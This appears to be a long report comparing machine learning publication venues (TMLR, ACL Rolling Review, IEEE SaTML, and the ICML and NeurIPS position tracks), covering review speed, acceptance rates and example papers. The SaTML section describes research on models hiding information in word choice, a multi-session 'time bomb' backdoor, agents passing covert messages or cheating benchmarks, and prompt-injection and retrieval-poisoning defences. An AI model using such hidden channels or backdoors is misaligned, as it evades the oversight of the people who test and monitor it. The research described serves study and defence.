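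The resubmission rules help slow work most. A revised paper goes back to its original reviewers where possible, unless the authors give a reason for wanting new ones. Any new reviewers write their own assessment before they see the earlier reviews. This reduces the waste Bengio complained about, in which every rejection sent the paper to new reviewers who started from nothing.

ACL Rolling Review is also more explicit than TMLR about unusual papers. It lists position papers, theory, surveys and reproduction studies among its contribution types, and its short papers can be opinion pieces. It welcomes negative results, including well-motivated ideas that did not work, though authors must explain why the result is "interesting and important". Papers must concern language technology and fit within eight pages, or four for a short paper. An argument about AI oversight in general would have trouble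 meeting the topic requirement.

By 2026 ACL Rolling Review had more papers than it could review. The editors conceded in *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) that in some cycles there were too many papers even counting only those properly prepared and submitted in good faith. Since October, the service has guaranteed review only to papers whose authors provide a qualified person to help with reviewing, usually one of themselves. The rest enter a lottery, and the editors desk-reject those that lose. The helper must also vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a leading conference. An independent researcher with a conceptual paper and no experienced co-author now has to persuade a qualified person to help and vouch for the paper before review begins, or else enter the lottery.

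## Transactions on Machine Learning Research in practice: speed, acceptance and credit

By early February 2026, TMLR had accepted about 3,500 papers, roughly twice its total at the end of 2024. This estimate comes from data that Zachary Robertson of Stanford University gathered from the journal's public OpenReview records for *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (2026). Robertson found 4,865 papers with at least three reviews and a decision, about 28% of which were rejected.

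Robertson dates the data to 6 February 2025 and the article to 6 February 2026. The earlier year is almost certainly a mistake, because TMLR had published only about 1,735 papers by December 2024. Robertson also counts 5,844 submissions in one place and 5,784 in another, but the results are based on the 4,865 decisions.

The editors' own figures cover the first three years. They come from Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*.

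| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | about 277 | 550 | 908 |
| Submissions per month | about 100 | about 100 | about 150 |
| Accepted, leaving out withdrawals and desk rejections | – | 66% | 69% |
| Accepted, out of all submissions | – | 50% | 51% |
| Median days from submission to decision, short papers | – | 91 | 97 |

A dash marks an unknown figure, and the 2022 paper count is the total minus the counts for the two later years. TMLR accepted about 51% of the papers submitted in 2024 and rejected about 23% after review. The other 26% were withdrawn or desk-rejected.

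The 51% is the fairer figure to compare with NeurIPS's 2025 acceptance rate of 24.52%. If a paper had a 24.52% chance at every conference, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 43% chance of acceptance within two attempts and 57% within three. Three attempts take about a year, so an author who would be satisfied with either venue can get similar odds from a single submission to TMLR in about a quarter of the time. The comparison is rough because different papers go to the two venues. TMLR's reviewers also don't judge importance, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are lenient about errors.

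### Where the time goes

TMLR's median of 97 days in 2024 was shorter than the 126 days Cho and colleagues give for NeurIPS that year. It was still well over the 60 to 70 days a paper would take if everyone met TMLR's deadlines. Papers over 12 pages took a median of 113 days.

Robertson measured only the last part of this process, from the third review to the decision, and included papers of every length and year. This stage took a median of 45.2 days. TMLR tells editors to decide within five weeks of the third review, but 82.5% of papers took longer, 60.4% took more than six weeks, and one in ten took more than 72 days. The median was 41.5 days in 2022 and has stayed at 45 or 46 since 2023, so growth after 2023 did not slow this stage.

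Subtracting one median from the other leaves about 52 days between submission and the third review, for which TMLR's timetable allows 28. The discussion and decision took about 45 days, against the 35 allowed. Medians from different sets of papers don't subtract exactly, but the difference between the two overruns is large enough to suggest that late reviews delay papers more than slow decisions do.

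TMLR's rules make an exception for papers that authors and reviewers are still discussing, so some of the late decisions broke no rule. But 571 papers in Robertson's data had three reviews and no decision yet. Robertson treats them as slow cases that would raise the true median, though authors may have withdrawn some of them after seeing the reviews.

Robertson also checked whether a long wait is a bad sign. Editors rejected 26.9% of the papers they decided in 15 to 35 days and 30.5% of those that took 75 to 100 days. The slower group has only 330 papers, so chance could easily account for the difference, and a three-month wait gives an author little reason to expect a rejection.

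Robertson concludes that the extra time is "pure process latency", meaning that it is spent waiting rather than on more careful review. The rejection rates can't establish this, because authors may have used a longer discussion to fix papers that the editor would otherwise have rejected. That would keep the rate flat even if the time was well spent. The dates of comments and revisions on OpenReview could help settle the question, but the audit did not use them.

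Ten extra days hardly matter to someone who has spent two years on a project, but they matter more to an author with a job application or a grant deadline. Robertson's main request is that TMLR publish typical waiting times so that authors can plan around them.

For the doctoral student with the 30-page proof, the typical wait at TMLR removes nearly all of its speed advantage over ICML. If the student submitted on 6 January 2027 and waited 113 days, the decision would come on 29 April, four days before ICML's decisions are due. The student would still have better odds of acceptance at TMLR and could submit in almost any month.

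TMLR closed to new papers over the holidays in both 2024 and 2025, so a paper finished in early December waits about a month before its review can begin.

### Enough reviewers on paper

In December 2024, TMLR had 2,026 reviewers, slightly fewer than a year earlier. At the default quotas, they could have handled about 338 submissions a month, more than twice as many as arrived. But action editors complained throughout the year that it was hard to find reviewers who responded. A large pool can also contain few people who know a particular subject, which is more likely to be a problem for unusual papers than for popular ones.

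TMLR began to run out of action editors midway through 2024, as submissions grew. The editors-in-chief wrote to people who had served as area chairs at NeurIPS and had published in TMLR, and by December the number of action editors had risen from 202 to 418. They also invited every first author of a TMLR paper to review, but the pool of reviewers still shrank, partly because they removed reviewers who had performed badly.

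Submissions to TMLR have probably increased considerably since then. The estimate of 3,500 acceptances implies that the journal accepted about 1,700 papers in the fourteen months after December 2024. If it was still accepting half of its submissions, it was receiving about 240 a month, which would make it much harder to cope with reviewers who do not respond.

The yearly limits on authors are one response to this pressure. Shah links such limits to a surge in submissions across journals, conferences and funding agencies. At TMLR even desk-rejected papers count against the limit. Reviewers and action editors get double the allowance, which gives authors who want to submit more a reason to help with reviewing. The limits are strict for the field. ICLR allows an author 20 submissions, more than twice what TMLR allows a non-reviewer whose papers all have nine authors.

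### From the journal to a conference poster

Many machine learning researchers hear about new work through talks and posters, which do not come with a journal paper. The boards of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML agreed in 2022 to let some authors present their journal papers at one of the three conferences. Naila Murray (2022), in *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*, traced the idea to natural language processing, where authors could already present papers from the field's main journal at conferences. Only papers from the Journal of Machine Learning Research qualified at first.

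TMLR papers gained access to conferences in stages. ICLR (2023) offered posters at its 2024 meeting to papers with a Featured or Outstanding certification, TMLR's two labels for important work. For 2025, ICLR also considered the opinions of each paper's action editor and reviewers. It planned to invite about 100 papers, and the final selection was 75. In October 2025, TMLR joined the three conferences' shared track and introduced the J2C (journal-to-conference) certification. Editors award it based on whether the action editor and reviewers say the paper would suit the track.

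To present in 2026, a TMLR paper needed one of these three labels and a publication date no earlier than January 2025. It was ineligible if its authors had already published the same contribution at a conference or presented the paper in the track. ICLR says that nobody reviews the paper again and that each conference accepts every eligible request until it reaches 150 papers. Authors normally present a poster. The paper does not enter the conference's proceedings, so it remains a TMLR paper on a publication list.

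The change was visible at NeurIPS within a year. TMLR supplied none of the 34 papers in the journal track of NeurIPS (2025), which all came from two other journals, but it supplied 64 of the 88 in 2026. That is still only about one for every 123 main-track papers. The two journals in the shared track filled only 80 of their 150 places, so lack of space kept nobody out. Authors may have lacked a certification, chosen ICLR or ICML, or decided that a poster was not worth the journey.

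This arrangement helps slow work because authors who avoided the conference deadlines can still present their papers up to two years after publication. It comes close to the plan Bengio proposed. One of the 64 papers at NeurIPS is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. It first appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and reached the conference's programme three years later.

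But the arrangement also suggests that a TMLR publication is not enough for many authors. ICLR hoped its first pilot would "direct more attention" to the journal's best papers, and authors who already had that attention would have less reason to travel to present a poster. TMLR's own labels also depend on the conferences for their meaning. TMLR modelled its Outstanding certification on their best-paper awards, and reviewers deciding on the J2C label have to judge whether a paper belongs at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. This brings back much of the judgement of significance that TMLR removed from its acceptance decisions.

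The evidence so far fits this less generous reading better. Judging by their titles, most of the 64 papers at NeurIPS present or analyse methods, and none is purely an argument. TMLR's top award, the Outstanding certification, has also gone to the kind of work that conferences already prize. The first, in 2023, went to *A Generalist Agent*, which describes a single network that plays games, captions images and controls a robot arm. The 2025 award went to *Mantis*, which is about training models to work with several images at once.

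The journal itself is more open than the selection for conferences. In the last week of May 2026, TMLR accepted a self-described position paper by Yuwen Tan and Boqing Gong, although its scope does not mention position papers. The paper is about machine unlearning, which means trying to make a trained model forget something. Existing methods mostly remove the influence of particular training examples. Tan and Gong argue that researchers should instead target pieces of knowledge or abilities, because the regulators and companies who ask for a removal can't see the training data and so can't identify the examples. They support this with findings about how people forget and a case study on a model that handles images and text.

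Since November 2025, TMLR has also let authors submit a web page with interactive figures and videos instead of a PDF. Distill pioneered this format, and TMLR's editors had been promising it for nearly three years. These articles still take as much work to make, but authors no longer need a specialist journal to publish them.

### Indexing and hiring

Some universities count a publication only if its journal appears in a recognised database. Several authors asked TMLR's editors to apply to two such databases, Scopus and Web of Science. Cho and colleagues recall that the requests concerned universities in South America and Europe. Scopus approved TMLR on 14 January 2025, nearly three years after the journal opened. The Directory of Open Access Journals, which lists free-to-read journals, approved it the next day.

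For authors at those universities, this may have mattered more than any certification. A paper that did not count under the rules in 2024 could count in 2025, even if the field's opinion of it had not changed. The change can also favour TMLR over a conference, because some of the same rules give more weight to journals.

Indexing does little for an applicant whose judges know the field and rank venues themselves. There is hardly any direct evidence of how such judges rank TMLR, and where authors choose to submit is only weak indirect evidence. Rieck's *If At First You Don't Succeed…* lists the outcomes of 30 papers since about 2018, most of them submitted to machine-learning conferences. Only one ended up in TMLR, after NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had each rejected it. That order suggests its authors valued a conference acceptance more, but this is one case, and TMLR did not exist for the first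 four years the list covers.

A TMLR paper probably counts as a peer-reviewed publication almost everywhere but carries less weight than a NeurIPS paper in many places. A student with only one result from two years of work may still prefer to risk rejection at ICML, because they would not have to explain an acceptance there to an employer.

### Does TMLR collect what the conferences reject?

The paper on Rieck's list fits the view of TMLR's critics, who regard the journal as a place for papers that conferences have rejected or that authors never thought important enough to send to one. Some reviewers have found the submissions weaker than those at conferences. TMLR does not require importance for acceptance, so if it works as intended, its typical paper probably should be less important than a conference paper. A more serious criticism would be that its papers are wrong more often, but neither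 the acceptance rate nor a history of rejection can show that.

Rejection by a conference is a noisy signal. Half of the 30 papers that Rieck lists were rejected at least once. One, which presents a method for generating molecules, was rejected four times at the three main conferences, the most of any on the list. ICLR then accepted it for 2025 and made it a spotlight, an honour for about the top 5% of submissions. Rieck and colleagues had rewritten and reordered the paper by then, but its basic idea had not changed. Reviewers' comments greatly improved other papers on the list, so some papers that reach TMLR after a rejection will be better than the version the conference saw.

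*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) provides larger-scale evidence from ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2025. Of 24,900 rejected papers, 71.2% never reappeared on arXiv or at any other indexed venue. The rest scored similarly to accepted papers on a measure of how they affected the direction of later research. Those that ICLR had narrowly rejected received only modestly fewer citations.

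This result weakens the assumption that a paper must be poor because a conference once rejected it. It does not show that the missing 71.2% were just as good, since authors are more likely to persist with papers they believe in, which makes the others a favourable sample. A search may also miss papers that came back under a new title.

The same study found that reviewers scored papers within one established topic fairly accurately, but gave scores that were too low to papers that connected separate topics. Those are among the papers that did most to redirect research. A conceptual paper on AI safety that borrows from economics or philosophy could easily be underrated in the same way, and its authors can submit it to TMLR after the rejection. TMLR's reviewers come largely from the same community and may be just as doubtful about the paper's importance, but those doubts are not grounds for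 rejecting it.

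## IEEE SaTML: a conference for trustworthy machine learning

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in February 2023, draws on both machine learning and computer security. Security researchers have long earned credit for showing that someone else's system fails.

Security and machine learning conferences were both already publishing work on trustworthy machine learning. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner presented a well-known attack on image classifiers at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The next year Aleksander Madry and colleagues presented a well-known defence at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A researcher who followed only one of these conferences would have missed either the attack or the defence. Papernot (2022), in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*,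 announced the new conference as a way to develop "a unified, coherent scientific community" for trustworthy machine learning. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel chaired the first programme committee.

Security researchers still have a large part in running SaTML. The IEEE Computer Society's technical committee on security and privacy sponsors it, according to IEEE SaTML (2026), and Papernot is also a programme chair of the 2027 symposium, according to IEEE S&P's *48th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*. The programme chairs for 2026, named in BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026), were Rachel Cummings of Columbia University and Konrad Rieck, who leads a research group on machine learning and security. (This is not the Rieck who listed the outcomes of 30 papers.)

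### Three kinds of paper

SaTML has invited the same three kinds of paper since its first call. The criteria below come from its call for the 2025 meeting, *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

| Paper type | What the paper should offer | Main text |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | New work, evidence or ideas, well argued and worth citing | Up to 12 pages |
| Systematization of knowledge | A clearer account of the ideas in a major research area, or compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief | Up to 12 pages |
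| Position paper | A "very well-argued" treatment of a broader issue, such as an open challenge, a technical perspective or an effect on society | 5 to 12 pages |

JSys' *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers* defines a systematization of knowledge, or SoK, roughly as an analysis of existing research that reaches insights a reader could not get from the individual papers, unlike a survey that summarises one paper after another. The format comes from security conferences. IEEE EuroS&P's *Call for Papers* excludes surveys without such insights and holds systematizations to the same standards as research papers, except that reviewers look for value to the community instead of novelty. SaTML's 2025 call lists novelty among the merits of every submission, including SoKs, though a new way of organising old results could presumably count.

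SaTML accepted position papers before ICML or NeurIPS had a track for them. In the first call, Papernot told authors they could support a position with "facts or principled arguments", so a paper without data could qualify. Papernot also promised that reviewers would not avoid controversial issues, and expected most positions to be nontechnical. The 2025 call omits these statements. It still doesn't require experiments, but authors can no longer cite the line about principled arguments if reviewers ask for data.

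All three types of paper go through the same review and appear in IEEE's formal proceedings, so a position paper is an archival publication, just as a research paper is. That should help researchers get credit for position papers, at least at universities that count publications by where they appear.

### Early rejection, discussion and revision

Authors submitted papers for the 2027 meeting by 29 September 2026. Under the procedure in the 2025 call, each paper first gets two reviews. If the programme chairs conclude from these that the paper has no path to acceptance, they reject it without requesting more reviews. For 2027, authors were due to hear of early rejections on 4 November.

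Early rejection saves reviewers work and leaves authors eleven weeks to prepare for ICML's January deadline. It is riskier for papers with unusual arguments, because two unsympathetic reviewers may be enough to reject one. Authors can respond only at the next stage, so they cannot clear up a misunderstanding before an early rejection.

The remaining papers enter a two-week discussion, which for the 2027 conference runs from 25 November to 9 December. Authors and reviewers exchange anonymous messages, and authors can revise the paper in response, as at TMLR. SaTML asks authors to focus on factual errors and the reviewers' questions.

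Decisions are due on 16 December. The committee can accept a paper outright or on condition that the authors make minor final changes, supervised by a "shepherd". It can also invite a major revision, an option that TMLR lacks. The authors then receive a detailed list of required changes and have until 21 January to make them. The same reviewers decide by 1 February.

SaTML invites only a limited number of major revisions. Okhravi and Pöpper (2025) report in *NDSS’25 Statistics* that 87.3% of major revisions succeeded at NDSS, another security conference, which accepted 16% of submissions overall (211 of 1,311). SaTML's rate may differ, but its procedure clearly has the same origins, since its 2025 call describes what happens to a revised paper in the same words as SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for the security conference CCS.

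This process is quick: authors wait eleven weeks for a decision, compared with twenty at NeurIPS, and a major revision adds only about seven. But SaTML takes papers only once a year. Of the practices it has not adopted from security conferences, having more than one deadline would help slow work most. IEEE S&P's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* lists two deadlines for one meeting, and CCS and NDSS also have two rounds each. If SaTML keeps its late-September deadline, the doctoral student who completes a proof on 31 December 2026 would wait about nine months to submit it.

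The 2025 call also requires authors to attach the latest reviews if another conference has rejected the paper, and to explain how they addressed them. Like ACL Rolling Review's resubmission rules, this reduces repeated reviewing. The rule is less welcome when NeurIPS has rejected a conceptual paper for "limited evaluation", because SaTML's reviewers will see that complaint alongside the paper.

### A small conference with few systematizations

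IEEE SaTML's *Program* for the 2026 meeting in Munich lists posters for accepted submissions numbered from 1 to 123. ICML published about fifty times as many main-track papers that year. The counts of systematizations below come from *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a list that covers several security conferences. The 2026 dates come from IEEE SaTML's *4th IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

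| Meeting | Submission deadline | Decision | Systematizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 September 2022 | 15 November 2022 | 3 |
| 2024 | – | – | 4 |
| 2025 | 27 September 2024 | 12 December 2024 | 4 |
| 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 6 |
| 2027 | 29 September 2026 | due 16 December 2026 | – |

A dash marks an unknown figure. Systematizations were about 5% of the accepted submissions in 2026. Of the 21 papers presented on the first day of that year's meeting, two were systematizations and two were position papers.

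Judging by their titles, the systematization papers have shifted towards privacy. None of the three in 2023 was mainly about privacy. They covered explaining models and whether algorithms that make decisions about people are justified. In 2026, four of the six were about privacy. With so few papers, the shift may be chance, but there is little sign in it that the format is becoming an outlet for broader questions about AI.

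### A systematization of data minimisation

*SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning*, by Robin Staab and six colleagues, was the first paper on the 2026 programme. Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. European and Californian privacy law both include it, and violations have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. The principle conflicts with machine learning practice, because developers usually want as much data as they can get.

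Staab and colleagues argue that much existing research on privacy and security is relevant to this problem, but that the researchers often don't make the connection. Different communities use different terms and measures, so an engineer trying to follow the law can't easily tell which methods apply. They propose a common framework that covers the path data takes through a machine-learning system, the points on that path where someone can reduce the data, and the adversaries who might try to obtain it. They then use it to review both work labelled as data minimisation and related work that isn't.

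Suppose, for example, that a bank records 40 facts about each loan applicant and finds that its model predicts almost as well from ten. If the bank stops collecting the other 30, nobody can steal them from it. If it still collects all 40 but removes 30 before training, the model cannot leak those 30, but a thief who breaks into the original records can take them. Both approaches count as minimisation and may produce equally accurate models, but the first protects applicants much better.

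The paper contributes a conceptual framework, and SaTML published it as a full proceedings paper. But this route, like TMLR's surveys, is open only to authors whose topic already has a literature to organise.

### A position paper on hidden memory

*Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, by Ahmed Salem, Andrew Paverd and Sahar Abdelnabi of Microsoft, is closer to the concerns of AI safety. Salem and colleagues point out that a language model's output often comes back to it later as input, so a model could hide information in its output and recover it then. They call this implicit memory. It would contradict developers' usual assumption that a model carries nothing from one session to the next unless someone stores it.

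Such a channel needs very little text. Suppose a model can choose between two equally natural wordings at seven places in a document. Its choices can then encode any of

$$2^7 = 128$$

values, which is enough to count from 0 to 127. Each time a user asks it to edit the document, the model could read the old count and write the next one, while the text still looked normal.

Salem and colleagues used this principle to build a working attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. Their backdoor, which they call a time bomb, activates only after a series of interactions meets hidden conditions. Testers who start every trial with an empty session would probably miss it, because no single session contains the whole trigger. They also consider how AI agents might use implicit memory to pass covert messages or cheat on benchmarks, and how hidden codes could contaminate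 training data.

The paper distinguishes implicit memory that someone deliberately creates, which is possible now through prompting or further training, from memory that might emerge by itself as developers optimise future models, which it describes as more speculative. The time bomb is good evidence for the first but provides little evidence about the second, which depends on whether training would reward a model for hiding information. The danger also depends on how developers connect their systems. If a model encodes information in its choice of wording, a program that paraphrases each output before the model sees it again would probably destroy that information.

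SaTML's reviewers were evidently willing to publish speculation about future models, at least when it came with a demonstration. The day's other position paper also relied on new evidence. Kevin Kuo, Chhavi Yadav and Virginia Smith argued that research on collaborative learning neglects the needs of organisations, such as hospitals, that want to train a model together without sharing their data. They interviewed potential users, software providers and academics, and found that doubts about performance, incentives and trust were limiting the method's use. Neither position was accepted on reasoning alone, though two papers are too few to establish what reviewers require.

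### Safety research with and without an attacker

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. Much practical safety research fits this approach easily. Several papers at the 2026 meeting studied attacks made through text that a model reads while doing a task. Yizhu Wang and colleagues trained a filter to remove malicious instructions from such text before it reaches the model, and reported that attacks then almost never succeeded.

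Chong Xiang and colleagues developed a defence for models that look up documents before answering. It divides the documents into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and combines the answers. An attacker who plants a few false documents can corrupt only a few of the answers. For some questions, this let the researchers prove a minimum quality for the final response, even against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

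SaTML also covers auditing and interpretability. In 2023 it published a systematization by Tilman Räuker and colleagues of methods for interpreting the inner structure of neural networks, the subject of Distill's Circuits thread. A 2024 systematization by Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined whether audits of AI systems lead to accountability. Papers don't have to rely on experiments. One 2026 paper drew on interviews and a day-long workshop with 20 Canadian chief information security officers, who felt least prepared to monitor AI systems once they were in use.

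Agent foundations, the theory of how an idealised agent should reason and choose, fits SaTML poorly. *Logical Induction*, for example, contains many theorems but does not study an attacker or a vulnerable system. SaTML's list of topics is not exhaustive, so the chairs could accept such a paper, but they would still have to find qualified reviewers on a committee they recruit from security, privacy and machine learning.

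SaTML suits some long-term arguments better than others. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes a network that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, which from the outside looks much like a backdoor. The paper could have presented the network itself as the adversary, and SaTML's reviewers would have recognised the problem. An argument about whether such networks are likely to arise would be harder to publish, because a threat model assumes the adversary exists. The position-paper category is broad enough for that question, but the author would have to persuade reviewers who are used to seeing attacks demonstrated.

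The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, co-founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, runs a conference with a wider scope than SaTML's. Its first meeting, in Paris in February 2025, brought together technical researchers and people who work on ethics and policy, so a paper about how societies should handle advanced AI fits its focus better than SaTML's. Authors who want to present the same paper at both need to check the association's publication terms first, because SaTML does not accept work already published in proceedings.

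## Position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS

ICML opened a separate track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025, giving authors whose argument involves no attacker another option. Both conferences publish the accepted papers in their proceedings and give them talks or posters, so a position paper there earns nearly the same formal credit as a research paper. But ICML requires each title to begin with "Position:", so an employer who values only new results can easily discount these papers.

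The new track made room for arguments about what researchers should do next, which rarely include the novel results that the main track requires. In its 2024 call, ICML expected to accept about the same share of submissions in both tracks.

### ICML's line between a position and a result

In 2025, ICML defined positions broadly, to include arguments for or against a research direction, policy proposals, calls to action, value statements and recommendations about how to do research. Reviewers judged whether the paper stated its position clearly, supported it, answered opposing views, cited the relevant literature and was well written. They also judged whether the topic was important and likely to inspire discussion. New research that advocated no position belonged in the main track.

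For 2026, ICML narrowed the track. It discourages both technical papers with only "a minor persuasive element" and nontechnical papers that promote unsupported opinion. For example, a paper arguing that everyone should use the author's new and better algorithm doesn't qualify. A position must now be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives", and ICML no longer lists value statements among the possible kinds of position. Reviewers also check for a call to action, which should specify who ought to do what.

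ICML made a smaller change that may matter as much. Reviewers now judge whether the position, rather than the topic as in 2025, is important and likely to inspire discussion. Almost any reviewer can agree that military AI is an important topic, but a reviewer who thinks a paper's position on it is wrong will find it harder to call that position important.

In both years, authors had to include a section on alternative views in the main text and respond to at least one serious opposing view. Position papers have the same January deadline as research papers, but their authors do not have to review other submissions. This exemption makes it easier for a lawyer or philosopher to submit, but it also means that the number of papers can grow without the number of reviewers growing.

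The call distinguishes positions from results more sharply than the conference programme appears to. Of the first 85 position papers that ICML (2026) lists, about 30 have abstracts that report new experiments, data analyses or theorems. This is often legitimate, because ICML asks for evidence. For example, Nikita Marshalkin tested 14 models that estimate a person's age from a photograph and found that they were far too poor at telling people apart to identify anyone. This finding directly supports the paper's position that such models do not process biometric data, for which several privacy laws have special rules.

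Other papers are closer to ordinary research. Lele Cao proposes a set of measurements for how hard a game world is to predict, and wants to require papers in the area to report them. That is hard to distinguish from asking everyone to use the author's new method. Ali Kayyam's *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* mostly describes experiments on whether image models rely on shape or texture, and its title states no position. Most of the 85 papers, however, argue from existing literature, case studies or concepts.

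### How many position papers the conferences accept

| Track | Submissions | Accepted | Main-track papers per position paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | – | 75 | about 35 |
| ICML 2025 | – | 73 | about 45 |
| ICML 2026 | – | roughly 220 | about 30 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | nearly 700 | 40 | about 132 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | about 970 | – | – |

A dash marks an unknown figure. The first two rows come from ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2024) and ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025). For 2026, the fact sheet from ICML (2026) gives 6,552 accepted papers and no separate figure for position papers, so the 220 is an estimate from the length of the programme listing. (Sokolov and Kogan count 6,352 main-track papers at the same meeting. The fact sheet's extra 200 may be the position papers.)

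None of the three fact sheets includes the number of position papers submitted. If ICML accepted them at the main track's rate of 27.5% in 2024, it received about 270 that year. By 2026 the number of accepted position papers had roughly tripled, while the main track had grown to about two and a half times its 2024 size. There was still only about one position paper for every thirty main-track papers.

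### The first year at NeurIPS

In *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, Engelhardt and Rudin (2025) invited authors to discuss what the field was getting right and wrong, and how governments, armies and hospitals might use or misuse its methods. The chairs of the new track deliberately ran it quite differently from ICML's.

The NeurIPS 2025 chairs first screened submissions heavily, desk-rejecting 140 of the 657 they received in May (21%), according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025). They rejected papers if they had trouble understanding the argument, if the title did not reflect it, or if the format was wrong, and they looked at each rejected paper twice. They also rejected what they called semi-technical papers, which presented a method with benchmark results and argued that the community should use it widely.

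Engelhardt and Gorman thought these papers belonged in the main technical track, but its deadline had passed on 15 May, a week before they reported the rejections, so the papers could not be submitted there that year. Many authors received only a few words of explanation. The chairs apologised, wrote to these authors individually and let a few papers back in after what they describe as intense internal debate.

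After withdrawals and desk rejections, NeurIPS (2025) fully considered 496 position papers and accepted 40, or about 8%. At the main track's rate of 24.52%, it would have accepted about 122. The chairs deliberately kept the number low. They planned to offer each accepted author new presentation formats and help with communication, so that a few papers would reach a wide public and start a discussion.

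This policy disadvantaged specialised arguments. The chairs acknowledge that they rejected some excellent papers because understanding them required expertise that would have limited who could join the discussion. Many people complained of a bias against technical topics. NeurIPS later gave two possible reasons, that some of the papers belonged in the main track and that the reviewers' expertise may have been skewed. The deliberate preference for broad appeal must have contributed too.

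#### A survey in place of a reply

The 2025 NeurIPS track did not allow author rebuttals. According to NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), rebuttals usually clear up misunderstandings about experiments, which reviewers of position papers do not evaluate. The chairs wanted disagreements about substance to take place in public. They also cited research suggesting that rebuttals can be biased and can expose reviewers to bullying.

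Authors instead filled in a private survey, where they could explain how they would revise the paper and request adjudication if they suspected misconduct. Area chairs read the answers, but authors could not discuss possible changes with their reviewers. Adjudication uncovered some misconduct.

The case against rebuttals is weak for position papers. A reviewer can misread an argument as easily as an experiment, for example by taking a claim about some systems as a claim about all of them. One sentence from the author might correct the mistake. Public debate may be better for the field than a rebuttal, but it doesn't help an author whose paper the conference has already rejected because of a misreading.

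#### Missing reviewers and late decisions

About 35% of the track's reviewers did not respond. If each paper had three reviewers, and each of them independently had a 35% chance of disappearing, the share of papers with a full set of reviews would be only

$$0.65^3 \approx 0.27 .$$

The chairs would have had to assign seven reviewers to each paper to be more than 90% sure of getting three reviews. They had to find emergency reviewers and concluded that future chairs should recruit and assign many more reviewers from the start.

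The search delayed the decisions from 18 September to 2 October 2025. ICLR and SaTML both had deadlines on 24 September, so even the original plan left a rejected author only six days to resubmit. The chairs expected the delay and advised authors to prepare their papers for other conferences before the decisions came out. Missing SaTML mattered most for position papers on security, since SaTML had a category for position papers and ICLR did not. The next chance to submit to ICML was in late January, although TMLR was open in the meantime.

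### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

NeurIPS reversed much of this in the track's second year. It restored a week of discussion between authors and reviewers and announced decisions on the same schedule as the main track. The chairs recruited reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks. Reviewers who are late reviewing a position paper can now expect the conference to withhold the reviews of their own papers, whichever track those are in.

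The shared pool should supply more technical expertise and more reliable reviewers. But it also means more of the people judging arguments mostly review experiments. NeurIPS lets authors state which disciplines and methods they used, which may help the chairs find a philosopher or an economist if the pool contains one.

NeurIPS also changed its criteria, putting more emphasis on how well a paper argues its position and less on whether it will create discussion. Under the new call, papers can support a position with "arguments from reasoning", as well as experiments, analysis of the literature and methods from any other discipline. This invites argument-driven work more clearly than anything in the main track's guidelines. Papers may address a small specialist community. NeurIPS's examples of suitable positions range from "Bayesian learning is crucial for LLMs" to "Deployment of agentic AI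 is hurting society".

Authors still have to ground claims about machine-learning systems in technical research, and NeurIPS warns them that the urgency of a position does not excuse a weak argument. That warning is relevant to papers on catastrophic risk, where it is tempting to treat the size of a possible harm as evidence that it is likely.

NeurIPS also requires a statement of up to 250 words on why the paper suits the position track. The chairs use it to check individual papers and to refine the criteria for later years. The statement makes authors consider their choice of track, but the chairs may still reject a paper that clearly fits another one. They do not accept literature reviews.

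NeurIPS (2026) received about 970 position papers, nearly 50% more than the year before, and desk-rejected 178 of them for relying too heavily on AI-written text. It had said it wanted more consistent acceptance rates across tracks. The number of accepted papers is unknown, but if NeurIPS accepted the remaining submissions at the main track's 2025 rate, it would take up to about 190, almost five times as many as in the position-paper track's first year.

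### A paper on metaphysics under ICML's criteria

Paras Chopra's *Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences*, which ICML accepted in 2026, is a good test of what the criteria allow because it is a philosophical argument. It considers questions such as whether language models can be conscious and what artificial general intelligence is. Chopra argues that we should judge answers to these questions by their practical consequences, not by whether they are supposedly true, and that a concept's value lies in the new research it makes possible.

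Chopra bases this on pragmatism, a philosophical tradition that ties the meaning and worth of ideas to their practical effects, and turns it into a two-step method. Researchers first separate the different meanings a word has in ordinary language, then use those meanings to invent new experiments.

The word "conscious" can mean being awake, being aware of one's own mental states or being able to feel pain. To test for the second, a researcher could alter a model's internal activations in a known way and check whether the model reports a change when asked about its own state. The result wouldn't settle whether the model is conscious, but it would reveal something new about the model. Chopra thinks the purpose of the concept is to lead to discoveries like this.

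The paper meets the criteria for a position and a call to action, since it states its thesis in the title and makes recommendations for researchers, decision makers and reviewers. Its importance is easy to defend because companies and governments already argue about consciousness and general intelligence.

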